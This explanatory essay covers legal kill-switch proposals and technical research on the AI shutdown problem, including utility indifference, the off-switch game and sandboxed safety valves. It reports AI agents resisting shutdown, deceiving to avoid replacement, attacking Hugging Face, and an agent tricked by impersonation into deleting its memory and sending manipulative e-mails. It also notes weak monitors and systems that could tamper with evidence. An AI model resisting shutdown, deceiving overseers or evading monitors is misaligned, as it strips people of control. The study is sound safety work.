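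California's broader trigger would not have helped Hugging Face much either, because nobody who could have stopped the agents knew about the threat. The campaign group ControlAI warns in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. Hugging Face did not even know whom to call. A useful rule might let the victim of an attack ask an agency to have every large developer check within a day whether its agents are involved. Perez proposes more generally that supervising authorities and independent evaluators have an enforceable right to the evidence on which a decision to stop would be based.

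The bill would probably not have authorised the June order against Anthropic. The evidence came from researchers who were testing the safeguards, and nobody has publicly identified an incident that would qualify. If Anthropic's account is right, that would have been a good result. But the bill does not prevent the Commerce Department from using export controls again, so an official who could not meet the bill's conditions could use the older law instead.

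### Misuse, mistakes and foreign users

A government with the power to shut down AI systems might use it against a company it dislikes. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* reports that when the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic in 2026, a federal judge found that this was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. The June order came from a different department and may be unrelated to that dispute, but without published reasons, the company's customers cannot be sure.

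The House bill would provide better protection than export law did in June. The Secretary would have to identify a covered incident, consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and report to Congress. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington.

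A request for reconsideration would not suspend the order, and the bill sets no deadline for the court. A company that only just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, while defying an order could cost it $20 million a day, so it would almost certainly obey the order before contesting it. That is sensible in an emergency, but an unjustified order could do most of its damage before a judge considered it.

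Orders can also be mistaken without being malicious. Senator Paul worries that a broad mandate would cover everything from search engines to the software doctors use to check prescriptions. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further, arguing that a required shutdown capability would itself lead to disaster. Paul's objection is weaker against the House bill, which covers only very expensive and profitable systems, but hospitals may rely on those systems through other companies' products. The bill requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but does not repeat that requirement for emergency orders.

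A time limit would reduce the cost of mistaken shutdowns. Suppose that shutting down a widely used model costs its customers $50 million a day and would prevent $2 billion in damage if the alarm is genuine. A one-day shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of a genuine alarm is above 2.5%. A 19-day shutdown, as long as the one in June, would cost $950 million and is worthwhile only if the chance is above 47.5%. It would therefore be reasonable to let an official order a one-day shutdown on weak evidence but require much better evidence to extend it. The House bill sets no time limit and applies the same test to short and long shutdowns.

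Another safeguard is to require the least restrictive measure that would work. The bill requires only that action be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which does not clearly oblige the Secretary to try something narrower first. In June, the government could have asked Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests to a weaker model until it had trained the new filter. Fable 5 already did this with requests that its safeguards flagged. This would have inconvenienced programmers, but translators and accountants could have kept working.

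Foreign users have the least protection. The June directive targeted them, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. If developers build those controls, the government could cut off only foreign users next time. Such an order would be easier to issue because it would not affect American voters. The House bill would not help foreign customers much, because they might receive notice of an order but only the developer could challenge it.

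The bill also doesn't specify when a system may run again. In June, Anthropic and the government settled this by negotiation. When the controls ended, the company published a list of commitments to the government, including earlier access to new models and a significant share of its computing power for joint research. Anthropic presents these partly as a continuation of existing work, and they may be good ideas. But a company whose main product is offline can't easily refuse a request, even one that has little to do with the original danger. An order could instead state at the outset what the developer must show before restarting, such as that a filter blocks the reported technique in 99% of attempts. The order could then lapse once an independent tester confirms the result.

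## What would make an AI system accept being stopped?

A government can order a shutdown and a company can practise carrying one out, but both depend on the system not resisting, and a capable enough AI agent might resist. Perez thinks engineers have made real progress on this problem but have not yet found a robust solution.

### Controllability and corrigibility

ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification published in 2024, covers controllability, the property of an AI system that lets a person or another outside agent intervene in how it functions. It addresses, among other things, whether the controller can observe the system's state and how control passes from one party to another. The invoice agent is controllable to the extent that a clerk can see what it is doing and revoke its logins.

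Corrigibility concerns how the agent itself behaves when people try to correct it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the definition that Nate Soares and colleagues gave in 2015. A corrigible agent:

- tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
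- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

A system can be controllable without being corrigible, and vice versa. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that does not know people can shut it down and could not stop them. Its developers control it completely, so its corrigibility hardly matters. An agent that would obey any command to stop is still not controllable if its owner has no way to send it one.

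Most of the proposals below address a narrower task, which researchers call the shutdown problem. The goal is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Without the last condition, the problem would be trivial, because a program that does nothing would not resist shutdown.

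Even this task involves more than obedience. *Human Control* (2023) separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, which must include any further agents it has created. If the invoice agent has handed half its work to a second agent, shutting down only the first leaves half the payments running. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), *Human Control* also requires that the agent keep people informed enough to know when to ask for a shutdown, and that the shutdown cause no harm.

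This literature often describes agents as wanting or preferring things. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, uses "preference" only to describe behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it reliably chooses X over Y. Many of the models also give the agent a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and assume the agent picks the action with the highest expected number.

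### The reason to keep running

The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee. Disabling its off switch serves that objective, even if the machine has no fear of death, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell says the same of curing cancer and calculating the digits of pi, in a passage quoted in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026).

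Alexander Turner and colleagues put this argument in mathematical form. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that in their model, shutdown is a state the agent can never leave, while an agent that stays on can still reach many other states. Shutdown is the best state only for an agent with a very particular goal.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) extends the argument to agents that have learned their goals through training. Suppose such an agent meets an entirely new situation, in which it can shut down or move to any of nine states that it can keep returning to. A reward function is a rule that scores each state. For every reward function under which shutting down is best, swapping the shutdown score with that of each of the nine states in turn gives nine others under which a patient agent would rather stay on. If the agent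 is equally likely to have learned each of these reward functions, it favours shutdown at most one time in ten.

Thorstad objects to the assumption that all goals consistent with an agent's training are equally likely, because it implies that training places no constraint on what the agent does in unfamiliar situations. But an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if its training never included one. Similarly, an agent that has learned to honour many kinds of request may also honour an unfamiliar request to shut down.

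He also points out that an agent may have several goals. Staying on might help it finish the invoices but conflict with another goal, such as respecting its owner's wishes. Its choice then depends on how much weight it gives each goal.

These objections are convincing against the claim that nearly every capable agent will resist shutdown. But an unfinished task still gives an agent a reason to keep running. Something else in the agent's design or training has to outweigh or cancel that reason, and researchers have proposed several ways to do this.

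### Compensating the agent for shutdown

One proposal, utility indifference, cancels the reason to keep running by adding a compensation to the agent's utility whenever someone presses the button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) traces the principle to work by Stuart Armstrong in 2010, and Soares and colleagues studied it in their paper of 2015. In a simple version, the agent's utility is

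- *N*, its normal utility, if nobody presses the button;
- *S* + *C* if somebody does, where *S* rewards shutting down properly and *C* is the compensation.

The designer sets *C* to the *N* the agent would expect without a press, minus the *S* it would expect after one.

Suppose the invoice agent expects 100 units of utility from finishing its work and 5 from shutting down properly, which means closing its files and giving up its logins. The compensation for a button press is then 95. The agent gets 100 if nobody presses the button and 5 + 95 = 100 if somebody does, so it gains nothing by preventing or causing a press. After a press, it still does better by shutting down properly, because otherwise it gets only the 95.

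An agent may still avoid a check if the designer calculates its compensation for shutdown too late. Suppose stopping for a clerk's check delays the work and reduces its value from 100 to 90. If the designer works out the compensation only once the check has begun, the agent gets 90 whether or not the clerk presses the button, but it would get 100 by avoiding the check. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* shows that a naive version of utility indifference can fail in this way, and suggests giving the agent the value it would have expected if it had avoided shutdown.

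Even if the calculation is correct, a more basic problem remains because an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the button working. If the button breaks and repairing it would reduce the agent's payoff from 100 to 99, the agent does better by leaving it broken. It also has no reason to ensure that new agents it creates will shut down. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) recounts that Soares and colleagues proved that the designs they considered failed one of their own requirements, which concerned new agents, and concluded that the problem was still wide open.

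Indifference is also fragile. If the compensation is 94 instead of 95, the agent gains by preventing a press, and if it is 96, the agent gains by causing one. *Absolutist AI* (2023) calls this balance nearly impossible to strike. The scheme also assumes that a designer can write a term directly into the agent's utility function, but developers of large language models mostly shape behaviour through training and have no such function to edit.

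### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

An agent that learns from rewards might learn to avoid interruptions even if it had no reason to at the start. Suppose the invoice agent earns 10 points for paying a large invoice and 6 for paying a small one. A clerk stops half of the large payments, which then earn nothing, but never stops the small ones. Large invoices therefore earn 5 points on average, so the agent learns to neglect them in favour of small ones.

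In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed a property called safe interruptibility to prevent this. In their model, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's chosen action with another. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines an agent as safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it learns behaviour that would eventually earn the most reward possible if the interruptions stopped. Interruptions must sometimes fail at first so that the agent gets enough experience to learn from, but their chance of success rises towards certainty.

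Whether an agent is safely interruptible depends on its learning algorithm. Q-learning estimates the value of a step by assuming that the best available action will follow it, so it assigns a value of 10 to opening a large invoice, the reward for then paying it, even if the clerk often prevents the payment. The Sarsa algorithm uses the action that actually follows, so the clerk's interruptions lower its estimate to 5. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) reports that Q-learning is safely interruptible but that Sarsa and policy-gradient methods are not, though a simple modification sometimes fixes this. Policy-gradient methods make actions more likely if they led to high rewards in practice. The distinction matters because developers commonly use these methods to train language models.

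The result for Q-learning holds only if the agent explores enough, and *Enter the Matrix* (2017) adds that the designers must relax one of the algorithm's parameters slowly enough. The guarantee also covers only what the agent learns from interruptions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* warns that its simplified test for the property can fail if the agent knows in advance whether an interruption is coming. An agent that understands what a shutdown button does could have a reason to disable it before ever being interrupted.

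Failing to learn from interruptions can also be a mistake. If the clerk keeps halting large payments because many of the invoices behind them are fraudulent, the agent should learn from that, but a safely interruptible agent continues to value those payments as if the clerk had never objected.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats a person's decision to stop an agent as evidence about what that person wants. In the model, the agent aims to maximise a human's utility but does not know exactly what that utility is. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the agent off.

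Suppose the invoice agent is considering a large advance payment to a supplier. It believes that the payment is worth +10 to its owner with probability *p*, and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10.

If *p* is 0.6, acting is worth 2. A perfectly rational human would allow every good payment and stop every bad one, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6. The agent defers because she has information that it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors prove that such an agent never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and that it strictly gains if it is unsure whether the action is good.

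Real overseers make mistakes. Let *q* be the probability that the human judges correctly, whether the payment is good or bad. She allows a good payment with probability *q* and wrongly allows a bad one with probability 1 − *q*, so deferring is worth

10*pq* − 10(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 10(*p* + *q* − 1).

At *p* = 0.6 this is 10*q* − 4, which exceeds the 2 from acting only if *q* is above 0.6. More generally, when *p* is at least 0.5, acting is at least as good as switching off, so the agent defers only if

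10(*p* + *q* − 1) > 20*p* − 10,

which simplifies to *q* > *p*. The human has to be more likely to judge the payment correctly than the agent thinks the payment is to be good. When *p* is below 0.5, the agent's alternative is to switch itself off, and it defers only if *q* is greater than 1 − *p*.

For an overseer who is right 90% of the time, the values are these:

| Agent's belief that the payment is good (*p*) | Act at once | Switch off | Defer | Best option |
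|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −9 | 0 | −0.5 | Switch off |
| 0.3 | −4 | 0 | 2 | Defer |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 5 | Defer |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 | 7 | Defer |
| 0.95 | 9 | 0 | 8.5 | Act at once |

As systems become more confident in their judgements, they will defer only to increasingly reliable overseers. An agent that is 99% sure defers only to someone who is right more than 99% of the time, and evidence suggests that few real overseers are that reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the child an off switch.

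If the agent's confidence is justified, its refusal to defer does no harm in this model, because the human would block more good payments than bad ones. But *p* is only the agent's belief. Suppose it is 99% sure that each payment is good, but only 60% are. It expects 9.8 from acting and 8.9 from deferring to the overseer in the table, so it acts. Acting yields 2 on average, while deferring would have yielded 5. The off-switch game therefore gives the least protection when a system is confidently wrong, which is when people most need to be able to stop it.

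The result also depends on the stakes. If a bad payment would cost 1,000 instead of 10, an agent that is 99% sure expects acting to be worth −0.1, so it would do best by deferring to anyone who judges correctly just over half the time. Even a very confident agent may defer on dangerous actions if it recognises how bad the outcome could be.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse a more realistic kind of human, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They assume that the agent's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². Its incentive to defer is then

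Δ = *σ*² × *R* − |*μ*| × *K*.

*R* measures how strongly the human's decision depends on the action's real value, and *K* is the probability that she overrules the agent's best guess. The agent defers if Δ is positive. Uncertainty (*σ*²) strengthens the incentive to defer, while expecting the action to be very good or very bad (a large |*μ*|) weakens it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends this to any pattern of beliefs and human irrationality, and finds that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

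Designers might make the agent more uncertain about what its owner wants than the evidence warrants. That would strengthen its incentive to defer, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that it also makes the agent less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. For example, an agent unsure whether its owner wants any bills paid would ask about every bill, and the clerk handling those requests would soon approve them without reading them.

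How an agent learns about people can also weaken its willingness to defer. Developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a model on the replies. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out that someone who has to choose between two options she cannot compare may choose differently on another day. The agent may then mistake her lack of preference for poor judgment. They prove that an agent with an imperfect human supervisor stays under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the human wants.

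The off-switch game also lets the agent learn what the human wants only from whether she presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with another way to learn this might have a reason to disable the switch, find out what she wants, and then decide for itself. *Corrigibility Transformation* objects that the result assumes an agent that already aims to maximise a human's utility, which nobody knows how to ensure. An agent with some other goal gains nothing from learning what the human wants, so her wish to stop it gives it no reason to stop.

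### Preferences that ignore how long the agent runs

Thornley asks what would keep an agent from resisting shutdown even if its goals were bad. He begins with three theorems that show the difficulty. In the setting for the first, the agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause a press. These actions change only the probability of a press. In outline, the theorems are as follows:

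1. An agent that prefers the button to remain unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it.
2. An agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
3. An agent patient enough to be useful will pay costs now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will pay.

The second theorem reflects how a small improvement to either option can end an agent's indifference between them. Suppose the invoice agent is indifferent between shutting down at noon after paying 100 invoices and shutting down at five o'clock after paying 150. If the second option improves to 151 invoices, the agent prefers to run until five, and if the first improves instead, it prefers to stop at noon. The agent is indifferent to the button only when the two options are exactly tied, as with the compensation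 in utility indifference.

Thornley's theorems rest on several conditions, so an agent that is certain not to manipulate the shutdown button must violate at least one. Thorstad challenges the condition that the agent does not care whether it has manipulated the button, apart from the consequences. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. In the same way, an agent might prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. A request to stop also gives it evidence that continuing could be dangerous.

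This is a fair description of an agent that cares about what people want. Thornley does not dispute that such an agent would be safe, but he wants another safeguard in case training fails to produce it. The dog's owner can rely on years of obedience, but a developer may be unable to check what a new model has learned.

Thornley's solution is to drop the condition that the agent's preferences are complete. If an agent with complete preferences has no preference between two options, even a slight improvement to one will make the agent prefer it. People's preferences are often incomplete. For example, someone who prefers mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint might have no preference between pistachio and either kind of mint.

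He proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is roughly the agent's whole life from start to shutdown. The invoice agent would prefer to pay more invoices when comparing two lives that both end at noon, or two that both end at five. But it would have no preference between any life that ends at noon and any that ends at five, even if it paid a thousand more invoices in the longer one.

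Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of life is. It acts roughly as a person might if she were certain that nothing she did could affect when she would die. It would work hard in whatever time it had, but would not give up even a little to get more time. Thornley argues that this holds even for an agent whose preferences are badly wrong, such as one that cares only about making paperclips.

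Economists and philosophers have long warned that someone with incomplete preferences can be led through a series of trades and end up paying for something she could have had for free. An agent might therefore complete its preferences to avoid this, and so stop being neutral about shutdown. Thornley replies that it could instead make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but developers only need to be able to train an agent to do it.

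Developers train the agent by giving it less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, and by preventing it from seeing or remembering its earlier choices. The agent then earns the most reward by choosing a length at random and doing its work as well as possible within that length. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* reports that simple agents learned to do this in gridworlds, small simulated worlds where an agent moves between squares to collect coins.

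*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to more complex agents and to language models. According to the team's online summary, agents trained this way were 11% or 17% more useful in new gridworlds than agents trained normally, depending on the learning algorithm. The team also tested four language models on an unfamiliar task in which the models could sacrifice something to influence when shutdown happened. They did so 5 to 20 percentage points less often after training with the method than after ordinary fine-tuning, and 17 to 27 points less often when there was little to gain.

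These results are encouraging because the training affected behaviour in situations the models had not seen. But the theory describes an agent that never gives anything up to influence whether it is shut down, and a fall of 5 to 20 points may be far from that. The tasks were also simple, so success on them does not show that an agent with months of work at stake would stay neutral.

Thorstad's main objection is to the word "useful". The measure of usefulness compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a life of that length. Suppose an agent can collect at most 1 coin in a short life and 9 in a long one. An ordinary agent would choose the long life and collect 9, while a neutral agent would choose each life half the time and collect 5 on average. Both get a perfect score for usefulness, however large the gap in coins.

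How much this matters depends on who should decide when the agent stops. A manager who sets the invoice agent's working hours loses little if the agent has no preference about them. But she might want it to spend €1 on renewing a software licence so that it can finish the month's payments. If the only benefit of renewing is a longer run, a strictly neutral agent has no reason to spend the euro. She would have to include such renewals in its instructions or arrange them herself.

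### Giving the stop command absolute priority

Another approach is to make obeying a stop command more important to the agent than anything else. The simplest version adds a large reward for obeying. If that reward is 1,000 units, the invoice agent will stop when its remaining work is worth less than that, but will keep working when it is worth more. Any finite reward can be outweighed in this way.

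Benavoli and colleagues therefore drop the assumption that enough of one good can always outweigh another, which mathematicians call the Archimedean property. They use a lexicographic ranking, which works like alphabetical order, where "az" comes before "ba" because the second letters count only when the first letters match. The agent first compares its options by whether they comply with the person's instruction, and considers the value of its work only if they tie, so no amount of work can compensate for disobedience.

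An agent that always ranked shutdown first would never do any work, so the ranking has to depend on what the person has said. The agent should rank shutting down highest if she tells it to shut down, and continuing highest if she tells it to continue. Benavoli and colleagues show that, within their model, an agent with these preferences meets the requirements of the shutdown problem. They suggest that the same structure could make an AI system always put its developer's instructions above its users'.

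A preference for obedience above everything else is simple to state but hard to learn from examples of people's choices. A finite set of examples can show that obedience outweighed everything in the set, but an agent would see the same examples if obedience were merely worth a great deal.

*Absolutist AI* discusses a related design, in which the agent prefers that nobody press the button but has absolute duties not to interfere with it and to comply if it is pressed. This avoids the delicate balance that indifference needs. However, the agent still has a motive to look for loopholes in its duties, so designers have to state those duties precisely and train the agent to follow them.

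Absolute priority also causes trouble when the agent is uncertain. Suppose the invoice agent ranks its options by the probability that it will comply with any command it receives. Checking its inbox for a stop command once more might raise that probability from 99.99% to 99.991%. Because any improvement in compliance outranks any amount of work, the agent would keep checking and never pay an invoice. A designer could treat small differences as ties, but would then have to decide how much risk of disobedience to ignore.

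An absolute rule also gives great power to whoever can give the command. The agent that shut itself down and handed its privileges to a stranger with a false display name was, in a sense, too obedient. An agent that puts stop commands above everything else needs a reliable way to tell who has the right to give them.

### Making shutdown the goal

The proposals so far mostly try to prevent an agent from seeking its own shutdown. Conitzer instead considers making shutdown the agent's main goal, as earlier work did. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes one such model from 2016, whose agent tries to shut down immediately if it can. An agent that succeeded at once would be useless, so Conitzer wants shutdown to be too hard for the agent to achieve unless it is dangerously capable.

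His design has two sandboxes, or enclosures that restrict what the agent can do. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, and a simple, reliable shutdown button lies just outside it. The agent's main goal is to press that button and shut down quickly without affecting anything else. If it cannot reach the button, its second goal is to help people with their tasks. Designers would build the inner sandbox so that any worrying capability would be enough to escape it. For example, if they feared an agent that could manipulate people, they might let it out for solving puzzles about what other people believe, provided that the puzzles were easier than real manipulation.

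An agent too weak to reach the button would do useful work, while a dangerously capable one would shut itself down before anyone noticed the danger. This automatic shutdown is the proposal's main attraction, since the off-switch game relies on a human who recognises when to stop the agent and is willing to do it. Conitzer compares his design to a safety valve that opens when the pressure gets too high.

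He sketches a proof that developers who use it would never create a dangerous system, on four assumptions about each dangerous level of capability:

- Some lower level is already enough to get out of the inner sandbox.
- Developers will test a system between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
- That system will immediately leave the inner sandbox and press the button.
- Developers will then stop building stronger systems.

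Conitzer accepts that these are strong assumptions. Designers have to anticipate every dangerous capability, and progress must not jump past the level at which the valve opens. The agent must also actually have the goal its developers tried to give it. A model that learned in training to finish every task might delay its shutdown until it had also achieved its second goal, possibly by making large changes in the world.

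The goal itself can cause harm if designers specify it badly. An agent might choose a destructive way of shutting down, or create other agents to make sure it stayed off. It might also spend its time trying to reach the button instead of working. Conitzer thinks developers could set things up so that the agent soon does better by giving up on the button and turning to its task. If an agent took years to reach the button, it might shut down after hospitals or power companies had come to depend on it.

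The fourth assumption is about people, and may be the hardest to satisfy. A developer whose expensive new model keeps shutting itself down will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and restart it, and competition between developers would make the temptation stronger. Conitzer warns that strengthening the sandbox and restarting the model without first understanding how it got out would make the safety valve pointless.

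## How do the legal requirement and the technical accounts compare?

Laws such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act require companies to give people a way to stop a system. The technical accounts of corrigibility describe a system that would not work against those people when they tried. A company could meet one of these demands without meeting the other, because they differ on four points:

| | Legal requirement | Technical accounts |
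|---|---|---|
| What is the system like? | A product that halts when someone stops it, and stays halted | An agent whose goals may give it a reason to keep running |
| Whom should it obey? | An overseer whom the deployer appoints and, in a few countries, an official | A "human" or "programmer" whose right to give orders researchers take for granted |
| What counts as failure? | A company does not provide the stop, staff it or use it | The agent resists the stop, manipulates people or causes its own shutdown |
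| How does a company show compliance? | Documents, logs and a test of the stop function | A proof about an idealised agent, or experiments on a trained one |

### Does a stopped system stay stopped?

People sometimes scheme to evade an order to stop, but machines traditionally do not, and Perez argues that the law on stopping machines relies on this difference. Managers and engineers at Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests, and US courts sent two of those people to prison. An inspector who tests the invoice agent's stop function in March likewise expects it to work in September unless a person tampers with it. Gardhouse and colleagues think the AI Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries once it is in use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that the people involved have distinct roles. They doubt that these assumptions suit agents, which can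 act and adapt on their own.

Some rules do address resistance by AI systems. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists the loss of people's ability to direct, modify or shut down a model as a systemic risk, and includes deception among the possible causes. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. But these rules cover only the most advanced models, and the binding text of Article 14 does not mention systems that work against their stop button.

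The technical accounts make the opposite simplification. They address an agent's reasons to resist shutdown, but most describe a single agent with a single working button. An invoice agent with exactly the right preferences about its button could still leave a transfer pending at the bank when it is shut down.

Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in controlled tests. Nobody has measured how often this happens in deployment, and the tests do not establish the rate because the situations were artificial and the models often suspected they were being tested.

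Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, tried to get closer to ordinary use. They ran 21 models as agents in simulated situations, such as a hospital with too many patients. Nobody asked for anything harmful, and the agent had a safe option but also a possible motive for misconduct. A separate model judged whether the agent had taken a particular risky action, such as leaking data or deceiving someone. On average, the agents did so in 20.9% of cases. The rate was highest (26.0%) when misconduct would save effort, and among the lowest (15.8%) when the motive was to resist shutdown or restrictions.

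The 15.8% figure counts risky actions of any tested kind in situations built around that motive, such as lying about performance to avoid replacement, so it is not the share of agents that refused to shut down. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rate is relatively low because developers have trained their models specifically against resisting shutdown. If so, it may be a poor guide to how the models respond to less familiar kinds of correction. Still, for the owner of an invoice agent, the agent skipping a check to save time is probably a greater concern than it resisting shutdown.

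### Whose stop command counts?

An agent can also fail by obeying too readily, as one did when it shut itself down for a stranger using a false display name. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to break a small group of AI agents with e-mail accounts, chat access and their own virtual machines. The agent that shut down, Ash, at first refused a researcher's requests for sensitive information and told her to ask its owner, Chris. She changed her display name to "Chris" and tried again, but Ash noticed because the chat service gives each user a permanent ID.

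The researcher then opened a new private channel, still posing as the owner, "Chris". Ash had no record there of the earlier conversation and apparently judged her identity from the name and her tone. This time it obeyed, and deleted the files that held its memory and settings. On another occasion, Ash had refused when a researcher who did not pretend to be the owner pressed it to delete its entire memory file.

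Ash behaved well by the narrow definition of the shutdown problem, since it did not resist, but it failed by the fuller definition of corrigibility because the person giving the orders was not entitled to give them. Most of the technical accounts don't address who is entitled to give orders. The off-switch game, for example, has only one human, whose interests the agent is trying to serve. Under the AI Act, however, Perez counts four parties with some power to halt a high-risk system: the overseer, the deployer, the developer and the national authority. The Act specifies whom they must notify, but mostly not whose decision prevails if one wants to stop the system and another wants to keep it running.

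Shapira and colleagues note that Ash's owner could have put his permanent ID in Ash's instructions. That would help on this one chat service, but an agent that also receives commands by e-mail or telephone may have no comparable ID to check. They conclude that an agent remains open to such attacks if it relies on the identity people present, without cryptographic or multi-factor proof. The owner's device could sign each command with a secret key, much as a regulator would sign chip licences, and a program would check the signature before acting. Perez adds that this check, and the means of carrying out the stop, should work independently of the agent, so that the agent doesn't get to decide whether a valid command binds it.

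Strict authentication can keep people from stopping an agent in an emergency. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account. If the agent accepted commands only from its verified owner, she could not stop it.

A sensible compromise is to require stronger proof of identity for commands that do more lasting damage. Anyone could pause the agent, but only a verified owner could delete its files or change its administrator. Suppose a false pause costs €50 before the owner notices and restarts the agent, and a genuine one prevents €10,000 of harm. Accepting pauses from strangers is worthwhile if more than one in 200 is genuine. Under this rule, the researcher who impersonated Chris would have caused a short interruption instead of wiping the agent's memory.

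However, people can also use a pause to do harm. In another of the tests, a researcher persuaded Ash to follow a set of rules that the researcher could edit online. He later added a "security test day" on which Ash was supposed to make other agents shut down, and Ash sent one of them a manipulative e-mail to try to make it do so. A company that lets anyone pause its agent therefore needs to limit how often an unverified person can do so.

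### Can the stop lie beyond the agent's reach?

Perez concludes that stopping an agent must depend on controls it cannot alter, disable or bypass. He argues that a model's text takes effect only through ordinary software, so people can halt the system by revoking a login, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces.

This holds well for the invoice agent if the company keeps control of the program and the bank login. Once the company had revoked the login, no money would move, even if the model kept producing arguments against shutdown and requests for transfers. The company would not need to know the model's goals or whether its training had worked. That is a major advantage over the technical proposals, most of which depend on the agent having a particular kind of preference, which nobody can yet confirm it has.

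The argument weakens when the agent can change the software around it. The agents in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues could run any command on their machines, sometimes with administrator rights, and could edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions. If a stop function had been in one of those files, an agent could have removed it. Someone could still have switched off the whole virtual machine from outside, but that is less selective. Perez's principle still holds as a rule for designers, but many owners may break it by giving their agents too much access.

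Saying that an agent cannot alter a control is also a claim about security, and such claims are sometimes wrong. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to be able to read but not modify. A company that relies on an external control should have people with at least the agent's access and skill try to defeat it.

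Text can also take effect through the people who read it. A researcher, again impersonating Chris, told Ash that a man was threatening to harm people and asked it to warn everyone. Ash e-mailed its contacts, and within minutes several of them were asking about the message. Revoking Ash's login afterwards would not have changed what the readers believed. An agent could similarly persuade a clerk that an alarm was false, and the clerk would then not use a control that still worked.

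Finally, somebody or something has to notice the problem. Chen and colleagues tested an automatic safety filter, Llama Guard 4, on the records of 400 runs by the model GPT-4.1. Of these runs, 80 contained a risky action, and the filter correctly identified one of them. Other monitors may do much better, but a company whose monitor performed like this one would rarely know when to stop its system. Perez also warns that a capable system might tamper with the evidence used to decide whether to stop it. An agent's own dispositions therefore still matter, especially where it has wide access or people check on it only occasionally.

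### What counts as failure, and who can tell?

Suppose a clerk stops the invoice agent, and the model responds by requesting another transfer through a second account. The transfer fails because the program has already revoked both logins. An inspector checking for compliance with Article 14 would probably record a successful stop, while a researcher studying corrigibility would record a failure because the agent tried to get round the command. Both would be right. The company should want the researcher's record as well as the inspector's, because the attempt is a warning of what the agent might do if a control failed.

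Conversely, an agent can be willing to stop but have no means of doing so. During the argument over its memory file, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, but it replied whenever somebody addressed it. It had no way to filter messages or halt its own processing. A perfectly corrigible agent would have had the same problem, which a legal requirement for a working stop function would have addressed.

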